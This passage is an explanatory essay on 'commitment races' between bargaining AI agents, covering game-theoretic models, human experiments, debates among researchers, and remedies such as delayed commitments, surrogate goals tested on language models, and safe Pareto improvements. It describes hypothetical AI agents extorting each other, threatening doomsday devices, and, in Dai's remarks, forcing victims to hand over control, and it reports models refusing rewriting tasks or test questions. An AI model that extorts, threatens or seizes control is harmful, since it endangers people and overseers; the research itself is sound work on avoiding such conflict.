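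Suppose two sides have 100 units to share and the second can use at most 60 of them. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first side 62.5 and the second 37.5, which is 62.5% of each side's maximum. If the first side insists on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share and the second on its Nash share, their demands total 112.5 units, even though both are trying to be fair.

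One objection is that any capable AI would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that it would have to see it before committing, and the race rewards agents that commit before they have thought things through. Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are rare among people. He answers that software can bind itself more thoroughly and credibly than a person can, that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against, and that people do fight when no authority restrains them. He hopes that an AI that fell for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for so many other bad arguments that it could do little harm, but he would not count on it.

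Kokotajlo described his claims as weakly held and worried mainly about future systems with the power to do great damage. But the incentive to commit first does not depend on such power, and two purchasing agents could face it when bargaining over $10.

### How often commitments collide

Suppose two sides divide 100 points. Each can commit to a share *x*, which is more than half, or stay flexible. If only one commits, the other gives way and takes what is left. With *x* = 60, the payoffs to A and B are:

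| | B stays flexible | B commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A commits to 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This game has two equilibria in which one side commits and the other gives way, but nothing in the game determines which of two similar agents should give way. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side commits with probability *q*, leaving the other indifferent between committing and staying flexible. Committing earns (1 − *q*)*x* on average, and staying flexible earns *q*(100 − *x*) + 50(1 − *q*), so the two are equal when *q* = (*x* − 50)/50.

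| Share each side can commit to | Chance that each commits | Chance of conflict | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 75 | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

Each side would get 50 if neither could commit, so the ability to commit leaves each of them 2 points worse off when the demand is 60 and 32 points worse off when it is 90. Agents commit more often when the demand is larger, both because it wins more from a flexible opponent and because it leaves a side that gives way with little more than it would get from a conflict.

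These figures depend on each side correctly estimating how often the other commits. Suppose instead that the demand is 60 and each side believes the other commits only 10% of the time. Each then expects 54 points from committing and 49 from staying flexible, so both commit and they always collide. If each believes the other commits 30% of the time, each expects 42 points from committing and 47 from staying flexible, so both stay flexible and split the points equally. Quite small errors in these estimates can therefore determine whether the two sides always collide or never do.

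### Commitments that may fail

Real commitments can sometimes be abandoned. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, Crawford (1982) studied a game in which both sides make demands at the same time and can later back down for a penalty. If the demands are incompatible, each side learns its own penalty, but not the other's, before deciding whether to back down. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, summarises the result as showing that when a high penalty is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. A commitment that is usually easy to abandon is tempting to make, and if both sides make one, occasionally both will face penalties too high for either to back down.

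Secrecy about what each side would lose by backing down matters a great deal. Chlaß and Miettinen note that if both sides know these losses and chance plays no part, in the models they typically reach an agreement. Commitments then affect only how much each side gets.

The size of the demands also matters, because a moderate demand leaves the other side room to back down. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 points, a side loses 30 points by backing down, and both have claimed 60. A side that backs down ends up with 40 − 30 = 10, which is better than nothing, so they can still reach a deal. If both have claimed 90, backing down would leave a side with 10 − 30 = −20, so neither will do it.

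Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, found a bleaker result for commitments that sometimes fail to take hold. In their model, attempting to commit slightly reduces a side's payoff. They repeatedly rule out strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the other side does. If attempts always succeed, three outcomes remain: one side takes everything, the other side takes everything, or conflict is highly likely. If attempts succeed only with probability *q*, the single remaining outcome leads to conflict with probability *q*², which is 81% when *q* is 90%.

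A slightly unreliable way of committing can cause more conflict than a perfect one. Suppose B expects A to try to claim all 100 points, with a 90% chance of success. If B stays flexible, it gets nothing when A succeeds and 50 when A fails, which is 5 on average. If B also tries to claim everything, with the same chance of success, it gets 100 when only its own attempt succeeds and 50 when both fail, which is 9.5 on average. B should therefore try if trying costs less than 4.5 points. If A were certain to succeed, B would get nothing either way, so it would do better to avoid the cost. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* suggests that this result also requires that the sides can attempt commitments only before negotiations begin.

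When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule affects whether commitments waste surplus. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models players who can each declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than some minimum. Each declaration binds with a fixed probability. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the surplus. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave out a player who demands too much. A discount that requires all five firms in a group to order together would therefore be more exposed to commitment races than one that requires any three of them.

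People seem to race less than these models predict. When Chlaß and Miettinen let the proposer and the responder commit simultaneously, most still chose about half the money, and nearly every pair in the later rounds reached a deal. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which responders made similar commitments whether or not they could first see the proposer's. People share a habit of splitting things equally, which makes their commitments compatible even when they can't see each other's. AI agents from different companies may not share it.

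### Choosing not to look

An agent can also avoid being second by refusing to find out what the other side has done. One of Kokotajlo's readers pointed out that a driver in Chicken can put on a blindfold. If the other driver knows about the blindfold, he has no reason to throw away his steering wheel.

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested a version of this idea in Copenhagen with 254 participants. Two players each demanded a share of 100 points and received it only if their demands totaled 100 or less. The second player decided in advance whether to see the first player's demand. If players care only about points, a first player whose demand will be seen should ask for 99 or 100, since the second can do no better than take the rest. If the first player knows the second will not look, an equal split is the natural result.

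In the first of 15 rounds, fewer than 40% of second players chose not to look. By the end, more than 85% did. When they did not look, each player asked for exactly 50 nearly nine times out of ten. In another version, the first player could not tell whether the second would look:

| Did the first player know the choice? | Second player's choice | First player earned | Second player earned |
|---|---|---|---|
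| Yes | Not to look | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Yes | To look | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| No | Not to look | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| No | To look | 46.6 | 33.7 |

Second players who chose not to look at the first player's demand earned about 15 points more when the first player knew about that choice, and the first player earned no less. Second players who did look often punished a large demand by asking for more than was left, so more deals failed. But when the first player could not see the choice, he still asked for about 60, and a second player who asked for half without looking usually got nothing. Most second players understood this, and only 18% chose not to look in that version.

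An AI agent that wants this advantage has to convince its counterpart that it hasn't looked at the counterpart's code. That is hard because the agent's owner could have read the code on another computer and adjusted the agent's instructions.

Ignorance can also help the side making the offer. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2013), in *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining*, had proposers choose between two offers, one of which always paid the proposer more. Chance determined whether the two players' interests were aligned or opposed, and the responder always knew which. Proposers who did not know almost always got the option they preferred. A responder has less reason to resent a bad offer from a proposer who did not know it was bad and may have meant no harm.

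Another experiment, with 1,370 participants, tested whether responders would stay ignorant after receiving an offer. Some knew how much they would receive but not how much the proposer was keeping, and could find out for free. About 53% chose not to, and they rejected 6% of offers, compared with 39% among those who looked. Overall, responders given this choice rejected about as many offers as those who learned the proposer's share automatically, so the choice seems mainly to have separated people who punish unfairness from people who don't. Staying ignorant gave responders no bargaining power because the offer had already been made.

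### Programs that read each other

AI agents could use bargaining programs, which set a demand partly in response to the other side's program, instead of fixing a demand or refusing to learn what the other side has committed to. If B's program can read A's and adjust to it, one might expect the two never to make incompatible demands.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that agents might still end up in a costly conflict, even though in hindsight both would always have preferred some deal. Each must choose its policy before it knows what the other will do, and a small risk of conflict can be worth taking for a chance at a larger share.

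DiGiovanni developed this into a model in 2026. Before bargaining begins, each agent can commit to limits on the program it will use, and can open or close the channels through which it would learn of the other's commitments. It can also spend time thinking or develop new ways to commit. Bargaining starts once each agent has settled on one program and knows the other's. Each program then outputs a demand and a plan for what to do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the surplus accordingly. Otherwise, each agent carries out its plan.

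The early commitments can be partial. A might commit never to accept less than half and leave everything else open, or it might hand later decisions to a successor trained to follow certain rules. An agent that is not ready to prove its commitments can protect itself by closing the channel through which it would see the other's. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove that it will. B might make a large demand in the meantime to influence A. If A shows that it will not see any commitments for now, B has less reason to try. But B can close its own channel for the same reason, and both may then commit without knowing what the other has done.

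DiGiovanni considers three ways to prevent a collision. In one, B reads A's program on a trusted server before choosing its own. A can prepare for this with a clause that demands more if B looked first, since an agent that looks probably intends to adapt to what it finds. If A's program can't detect whether B looked, A can watch the server and commit to a large demand as soon as B has looked. B would then avoid a conflict but get a worse deal, so it may prefer to commit without looking.

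B could also commit, without looking at A's program, to a program that lowers its demand only if the two demands are incompatible. A can exploit this too. If B's program starts by demanding $5 but will accept as little as $1 to make the demands compatible, A's program can include a clause that demands $9 from programs that do this.

The last approach relies on the agents reasoning alike. If A and B are sure they use the same decision procedure, each can treat its own choice as settling the other's. Neither would then demand $6, because the other would demand $6 too. But two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts. An agent that suspects a difference like this cannot assume the other will match its restraint.

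DiGiovanni argues that an agent may decide against any of these precautions because taking it can give the other side a reason to demand more. He does not claim that collisions are inevitable or even rational. He also doubts that AI agents will play equilibria like the mixed one above, because an equilibrium requires each agent to be right about the other's strategy, and both have reasons to avoid learning it. Past behaviour is only a rough guide to that strategy, because earlier deals may have mattered less and the agents may have changed since.

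The model leaves out reputation and assumes that every commitment is credible. Two agents that order paper from the same wholesaler every week would have more evidence about each other. If an agent is known for exploiting counterparts that look first, they might stop looking, and the agent would lose deals.

### Whether sensible agents would race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that "act like idiots" when a counterpart appears to be committed. He says nobody can escape his policy of occasional refusals by committing earlier.

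The policy ends the race in the game above. Committing to 60 was attractive only because a flexible opponent always gave way. If that opponent instead gives way slightly less than five times in six, committing earns just under 50 on average, while staying flexible earns 50. If the opponent commits, an agent gets nothing by also committing and something by staying flexible. So when both agents are known to use this policy, neither has a reason to commit.

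DiGiovanni replies that this solves the problem only if nearly every agent adopts the policy, or if counterparts choose their own policies in response to it. An agent that wants $6 may refuse to adjust to B's policy, just as B refuses to adjust to the demand for $6, because each fears that adjusting would weaken its bargaining power. The same reasoning can therefore lead to a commitment to fairness or a commitment to exploit, and an agent can make either one without seeing what the other agent has done.

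Martín Soto gives an example in which the exploiter, A, could check what B considers fair and punish B for any standard other than A's own. If B responded to this incentive, it would adopt A's standard. Yudkowsky would refuse to deal with such an agent on its terms. Soto points out that B still loses the money, and he sees no guarantee that most advanced AI systems will share Yudkowsky's sense of which incentives to ignore.

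The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar contest in 1984. On a desert island, one person enslaves another by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The slave can escape by becoming someone who always ignores threats, because the threat would then achieve nothing. Parfit remarks that this works only because the owner foolishly failed to threaten to ignore such a change. The owner later forgets that the slave has changed and demands a coconut. The slave refuses, and the bomb goes off. Parfit thinks becoming someone who ignores threats was rational, but ignoring this one was irrational. Yudkowsky would reject that distinction, since a policy that an agent abandons when it becomes harmful to follow will not deter anyone.

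Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, is unsure whether it has a good solution even in theory. He does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general method of making decisions. He suggests that agents may just try to win races as cleverly as they can, with some trading and cooperation along the way. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural problem he cannot resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

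Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well. He is less sure that the AI systems people build will be like that, because the standard theories of rational choice recommend giving the best response to whatever the other side has done. But he is fairly optimistic overall, because once many agents refuse to give in to exploitation, trying to exploit them wastes resources. He also notes that most people would pay a ransom for a relative, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it.

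Dai is less reassured by human experience, because people often give in to threats and an AI that learns from them may do the same. He also expects exploitation to be worse between AI systems. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and fairly content, whereas an AI could demand that its victims build a system loyal to it and hand over control.

Fair demands have one advantage, which is that two agents can both get half but can't both get 60%. DiGiovanni accepts that this makes aggressive demands riskier, and he expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time. He denies only that this is guaranteed, since an agent that wants more than half badly enough may still take the risk.

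### Bargaining power or learning

Soto thinks all of these agents face the same trade-off. If an agent lets its demand depend on what it learns about others, it can avoid collisions, but others can then influence it by choosing what it learns. If it ignores that information, it keeps its bargaining power but risks a collision. It must decide which information to act on before it knows whether acting on it is safe.

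The right decision depends on what the agent believes at the start. For example, always refusing less than $5 is worthwhile only if more than 80% of counterparts adjust, so an agent should refuse if it expects 90% to adjust and concede if it expects 70%. The agent could improve its estimate by studying its counterparts, but it might also learn of the commitments it was trying not to respond to.

Some decision theorists recommend updateless agents, which follow whichever policy looked best before they received any information. Yudkowsky stresses that such an agent need not fear learning. If its policy is to refuse $4, it can read A's commitment and still refuse. Soto accepts this, but notes that the policy still comes from the agent's starting beliefs, which may be wrong. If two updateless agents start with different beliefs and each decides not to respond to the other's demand, they again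 face the game where both commit at once.

Soto also does not think that greater intelligence will necessarily help. A smarter player can beat a human at Go more easily, but not a copy of itself. Smarter agents will be better at both cooperating and gaining an advantage over each other, and it is not obvious which ability will improve faster.

Kokotajlo suggests that an agent can reduce the danger by choosing what to think about first. It could study bargaining in general and settle on a sound policy before it tries to predict what any particular hostile counterpart will do. This would help the agent avoid a rash commitment, but it would not help much if a counterpart had already made one.

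### A delay before commitments bind

Filip Sondej proposed a protocol called Boomerang that lets agents take back hasty commitments. Agents would make their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, that records when each one arrives. Each commitment would become binding only after a fixed period, and the agent that made it could withdraw it before then.

Suppose the period is one minute. A commits to $6 one second after noon, and B, which has not seen A's commitment, commits to $6 a second later. Before the minute is up, each sends the system an encrypted decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Because B's commitment takes effect later, B can make its decision depend on A's, and it chooses to withdraw if A keeps its commitment. A does, so B withdraws and accepts $4. Without the delay, both firms would have got nothing.

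The encryption stops A from announcing early that it will not withdraw, which would start a new race to announce first. If an agent reveals its decision too soon, anyone who learns it can cancel the commitment. A further rule lets the agents look for a better deal. In Sondej's version of Chicken, the driver who commits first gains 10 and the other loses 20 by swerving into a bush. The second driver can offer to stop, admit defeat and give the first driver 1 if the first driver stops too. The first then gets 11 and the second loses only 1.

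The protocol prevents many collisions, but it still rewards the agent that commits first. A wins because its message arrived one second earlier, so firms would have reason to pay for faster connections. The protocol also doesn't limit the size of the demand. If A had claimed $9, B would still do better to withdraw and take $1 than to get nothing.

Sondej acknowledges other weaknesses. B might refuse to withdraw because it wants a reputation for ruthlessness. An agent could also announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to encrypt and submit it, so that nobody else could prove what it had submitted and cancel the commitment. The greatest difficulty is adoption, because agents that can commit more easily somewhere else can avoid the delay. Most agents would have to use the system and perhaps penalise those that didn't.

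### Whether a superintelligence could solve the problem

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that there is no need to rush to commit. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could avoid predicting a counterpart's commitment until it had carefully chosen its own, and its counterpart would do the same. Each would know that the other could not see its demand in time to give way, so neither would have a reason to demand too much.

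The post also proposes commitments that limit the damage if the demands overlap slightly. Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie and commits to destroy whatever the other holds above 49%, plus another half point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they lose 6 points in total when their claims overlap by 2. Under the same rule, two sides that each claimed 60% would keep 20% each, and two that each claimed two-thirds or more would keep nothing.

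The extra destruction is meant to discourage greed. If one side claims 60% and the other 50%, the first ends up with 40% and the second with 30%. The first would have had 50% if it had asked for half. But the rule also makes each collision less harmful than it would be if any overlap destroyed the whole pie, which gives agents more reason to risk a large demand. An agent that claims 60% instead of 50% gains 10 points if its counterpart gives way. If any overlap destroyed everything, the agent would risk losing 50 points, so the claim would be worthwhile only if more than five in six counterparts would give way. Under the softer rule it risks losing only 10, so the claim is worthwhile if more than half would.

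The author at first gave the solution a 75% chance of working, then found what may be a fatal flaw a few days later. An agent might add an exception to its policy and yield to any counterpart that bound itself without knowing about the exception, reasoning that this is harmless because such a counterpart cannot have been responding to the exception. But if many agents reason this way, those that commit blindly to large demands will win, and the race may start again. The author now claims only that the rule can stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

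## Reducing the damage when committed demands collide

An agent can choose its policy carefully and still meet a counterpart whose demand is incompatible with its own. Even if the two cannot agree on what to demand, they can agree in advance to limit the damage if their demands conflict.

Suppose two countries claim a territory worth 100 to each. If neither backs down, they fight a war. Country A wins with 60% probability, and each side loses 20 from the fighting. A expects 60 − 20 = 40, and B expects 40 − 20 = 20. They could instead commit to hold a lottery whenever they would have fought, giving A a 60% chance of getting the territory. A would expect 60 and B would expect 40. Both are better off by 20, although neither has reduced its claim.

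The lottery is a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) defines the term as a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off regardless of their original strategies. A Pareto improvement is any change that helps someone and hurts nobody. This kind is "safe" because the parties don't have to predict how they would otherwise have bargained.

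Agreeing on a fair split is harder, because at least one side usually has to change its demand. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems go to war because one uses the Nash solution and the other the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both could keep those standards and still prefer a lottery to the war. Leaving the demands alone is also safer, because lowering a demand makes a side easier to exploit and raising one makes conflict more likely.

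### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that others will aim their threats at that goal instead of at something the principal cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. Alice tells the agent she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market.

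Suppose leaving would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $300, the advertisements would cost Bob $500 in lost sales, and his agent gives in to such threats 80% of the time. Bob now instructs the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent will still give in 80% of the time:

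| Alice's threat | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Run the advertisements | $220 | −$340 |
| Burn $100 | $220 | −$240 |

The surrogate goal saves Bob the $500 when his agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat. It doesn't protect him from extortion, since he still loses his market most of the time.

In this version Alice has no reason to prefer one threat to the other, so she might still threaten to run the advertisements. Bob could have his agent give in less often to ordinary threats, but if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal, he would have changed how his agent bargains for no benefit. DiGiovanni's agenda proposes a small reward for switching to the threat to burn money. The agent could be as likely to give in when Alice threatens to burn $100 as when she threatens to spend $101 on advertisements. Alice then saves a dollar whenever she carries out the threat.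 If she doubts that the agent cares about burned money, Bob can make the reward larger.

Alice has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal, so Bob needs some way of showing her its code or instructions. He doesn't need to work out how strong her bargaining position is, as he would if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone. The surrogate goal also doesn't make her worse off, whereas a commitment never to give in would.

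The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns against a surrogate goal that overlaps with the original one. If someone who fears being killed adopted the surrogate goal of preventing murder, a single death threat would target both goals. Even when the goals are separate, someone who wants to make the largest possible threat may threaten both. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that the parties often don't know exactly how attractive each threat is. For example, if Alice could secretly run the same advertisements for $60, she would rather threaten to do that than to burn $100.

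Surrogate goals can redirect only threats that the other side makes to get a concession. If the advertisements would bring Alice enough customers to pay for themselves, she is warning Bob rather than threatening him, and she will run them no matter how much his agent cares about burning money.

### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could give a language model a surrogate goal without changing the rest of its behaviour. GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, and people checked them twice and corrected most of them. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

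The researchers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026. The researchers had done their training runs two years earlier. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, which would have made the task trivial because they would treat every threat alike. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore empty or silly ones, so how often the models gave in reflects these instructions as well as their own tendencies.

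They compared four methods:

- **A prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat burned money like money spent on harming the user.
- **Fine-tuning**, which means further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it had answered the matching ordinary threats.
- **A three-step procedure** asked the model whether the text contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a decision. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
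- **The same procedure with a trained translator** used a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate conversations matter because a model told that the threat is only to burn money may give in less often. In the three-step procedure, the model that decides receives only an ordinary threat. If the first two steps work perfectly, it will give in to money-burning threats as often as to ordinary ones.

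The researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat and measured success by how closely a model's rate of giving in to the ordinary threat matched its rate for the surrogate version. Rates of 60% and 50%, for example, gave a squared error of 0.01. An average squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about three percentage points.

Small samples exaggerate this error. Two models that each give in half the time will rarely both do so exactly ten times out of 20. Chance produces an average squared difference of 0.025 between their observed rates, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this effect, so some of their error estimates are slightly negative.

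Fine-tuning matched the two rates best, the three-step procedure came close behind, and the prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same for every model. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step procedure produced usable answers from it in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers worked better than fine-tuning on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

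A model with this surrogate goal might also start trying to save burning banknotes when nobody is threatening anyone. The researchers checked this with 1,216 further scenarios, most of them about accidents and some about deliberate acts such as art performances. They also checked whether the methods changed other behaviour:

| Method | Change when money may burn but nobody makes a threat | Other side effects |
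|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Just over 5 points if the model reasons in writing first, over 10 if not | Changed responses to ordinary threats; sometimes lowered test scores |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points | Little or none on ordinary threats and general tests |
| Three-step procedure | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model | Little or none on ordinary threats and general tests |

The general tests covered knowledge, mathematics, coding and truthfulness. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of them with the prompt, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's performance did not fall. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because it had the fewest side effects overall. The procedure passes the original text to the model unchanged when it detects no surrogate threat.

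A newer model might follow the simple prompt far better than these did. The more important gap is that nobody in the experiment chose which threat to make, so it showed that an agent can treat the two kinds of threat alike, but not that real counterparts would switch to the harmless one. The models could also only give in or refuse. Bob's agent might instead buy its own advertisements to repair his reputation, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

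### Programs that renegotiate

When both agents are programs that can read each other, they can put the remedy in their code. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate this with two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. Their principals can meet only if both assistants choose the same slot:

| Slot that both choose | First principal gets | Second principal gets |
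|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No common slot | 0 | 0 |

Each assistant may be confident enough that the other will give way to commit to its own principal's favourite slot. If both do so, nobody meets. A renegotiation program keeps the original demand but adds a procedure for this case:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its original strategy.
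2. It works out what would happen if both programs followed their original strategies.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, it proposes one that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If the other program proposes the same outcome, both carry it out. Otherwise they follow their original strategies.

Here both programs might propose slot 3, so that each principal gets 1 instead of 0. The assistants still demand slots 1 and 2, and an assistant whose counterpart gives way still gets its favourite slot.

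A simulated conflict works the same way. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50% of the influence over those values, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but if these are incompatible, both propose that each side try to take over without using doomsday devices. They could go further and honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent, though he acknowledges important differences.

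### A guaranteed minimum

The two sides may propose different improvements, and their demands would then collide again. In the territorial dispute, A might accept only the lottery that matches its 60% chance of winning, while B insists on even odds. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved a theorem that partly solves it.

The setting is an open-source game, in which the parties submit programs that read each other's code before acting. Everyone knows how much each party values every outcome, but a party can be wrong about which program it will face. Each party chooses the program that seems best given its beliefs.

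The theorem concerns programs that list several acceptable outcomes instead of proposing just one. If the original demands collide and the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome that the parties cannot improve on within the overlap. If the lists don't overlap, the demands still collide.

Under the theorem's assumptions, neither party has a reason to object to a list long enough to secure each of them a minimum payoff, which is the least that party could get from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the scheduling example, the efficient outcomes include slots 1 and 2, so the minimum is 1 for each principal.

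To see why, suppose the assistants are about to end up with nothing. The first can add to its list every outcome that gives the second principal exactly 1 and its own principal at least 1. If the second assistant does the same with the principals swapped, the lists overlap where both principals get 1. Neither assistant has offered the other's principal more than that principal would get if its assistant gave way completely, so neither offer gives the other assistant a reason to bargain harder.

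The lists must also depend on the other program. Suppose the lists already overlap at an outcome that gives the first principal 2 and the second 0.5. Adding the outcome where both get 1 could lead the selection rule to choose it instead, which would reduce the first principal's payoff from 2 to 1. The first assistant therefore adds that outcome only against programs where doing so won't lower its principal's payoff.

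In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues compare the result with Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal, in which each side lists progressively worse deals. That procedure guarantees the same minimum if everyone uses it, but Yudkowsky did not prove that each party would choose to. They also explain that the minimum cannot be raised in general, because under some beliefs that the theorem allows, parties have no incentive to accept fallback outcomes that guarantee more.

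The guaranteed minimum is valuable when a collision would be a disaster. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 points and each would lose 50 in a collision. The worst efficient division for either side gives it nothing, so the theorem guarantees each side at least 0 instead of −50. Similarly, if both sides would rather concede everything than be annihilated, they avoid annihilation.

The theorem requires each party to be certain that using a program that renegotiates or lists these extra outcomes won't make the other party bargain harder. It also assumes that a party prefers the longer list when it expects both lists to do equally well. The parties must choose their programs independently, and each program must be able to read the other exactly and recognise whether it follows the required template.

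### Promises that others can check afterwards

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for improvements that don't require either side to read the other's code or mind. They study commitments that an observer can check from the parties' actions, and that a court or the threat of a lost reputation could enforce.

In their main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can send its navy to occupy the disputed part or merely announce a claim. If both send their navies, they fight. The countries agree to write their choices on pieces of paper and turn them over at the same time. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a token game, since the written choices affect the real world only because the countries have agreed what will follow from them. A public random draw then helps decide what they actually do:

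| What they choose | Payoffs without the agreement | Expected payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First announces, second sends navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The extra value comes from outcomes the countries would not reach by themselves. If one country controls the whole seaway, it gets 8 and the other loses 1, for a total of 7, which is higher than in any outcome without the agreement. If the first country writes "navy" and the second writes "announce", the first has a two-thirds chance of getting the whole seaway and the second has a one-third chance, so they average 5 and 2 respectively.

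Each payoff with the agreement is 2 plus 0.6 times the original payoff. Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the case in which both countries choose their navies, but this formula gives −4. The countries could produce that payoff by drawing lots, with equal chances, between joint control and an actual war.

Keeping some chance of war stops the agreement from making the countries more aggressive. Without the agreement, a country does better by sending its navy if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is below 3/13, or about 23%. With the payoffs of −4, the threshold is the same. The proof assumes that parties play two games the same way if the games differ only in such a rescaling of payoffs.

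This kind of agreement isn't possible when the two parties might otherwise reach two or more different outcomes that are already efficient, because no token game can then preserve their incentives while leaving both at least as well off in every case. For example, if either agent might win $6 of a $10 discount and leave the other $4, both splits already use the full amount, so this method can't help.

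The parties can also promise not to take certain actions, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament. An observer can easily check such a promise, but deciding whether a game has any disarmament that safely helps everyone is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. Alternatively, the parties can credibly reveal what they would have done and jointly commit to a better outcome. Such an improvement exists whenever a wasteful outcome is still possible after ruling out choices that are always worse than some alternative. For example, two agents that would both have demanded $6 could take $5 each, but someone has to establish that they would have made those demands without the remedy.

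### Cheaper failure may encourage larger demands

Agents that expect an easy way out of conflict may demand more, just as people with fire insurance may be less careful with candles. Suppose again that two sides are dividing 100 points, and that each can commit to demanding 60 or stay flexible. If both commit, each loses 50 points. In the mixed equilibrium, each side commits 10% of the time, so they collide 1% of the time, and each gets 49 points on average.

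A remedy that reduces the loss from a collision to zero makes committing less risky. As in the earlier version of this game, each side then commits 20% of the time and expects only 48 points. Each collision does less damage, but the sides make aggressive demands so much more often that both end up worse off. This doesn't contradict the definition of a safe Pareto improvement, which compares outcomes with the original strategies held fixed, because here the remedy changes which strategies the sides choose.

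DiGiovanni's agenda discusses two conditions meant to prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part in the remedy. The counterpart then has no reason to fear that taking part will weaken its position. The programs in the theorem meet this condition, because the parties choose them independently and each program makes its original demand whether or not the other renegotiates.

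Participation independence does not stop an agent from raising its demand because it expects the remedy to be available. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, even though it would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would refuse. Foreknowledge independence rules this out by requiring the agent to make the demand it would have made with that knowledge. The agents in the 100-point example can satisfy participation independence and still violate foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni says that some researchers consider the stronger condition important but that the precise argument for it is unclear.

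A counterpart might also refuse to take part and demand more from agents that do. The theorem excludes this by assumption. DiGiovanni defends the assumption by arguing that an agent can offer a fallback only to counterparts that don't bargain harder against it, so bargaining harder would forfeit the benefit. But a counterpart may miss that condition, notice only that the agent uses such remedies, and conclude that the agent is easy to pressure. The published program also lacks the condition and offers its fallback to any program of the same general type. DiGiovanni thinks a conditional offer would fix this but has not yet confirmed it formally.

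Other replies are also unproved. Unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the main argument still holds when one side commits first, but the researchers still need to check it. They also don't know whether surrogate goals could replace exact inspection of how a program would have acted in other circumstances. The theorem solves the problem of rival improvements only up to the minimum it guarantees. Oesterheld also objects that showing a new strategy is better than the usual one doesn't show that agents should choose it over every other alternative.

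### Commitments made too early

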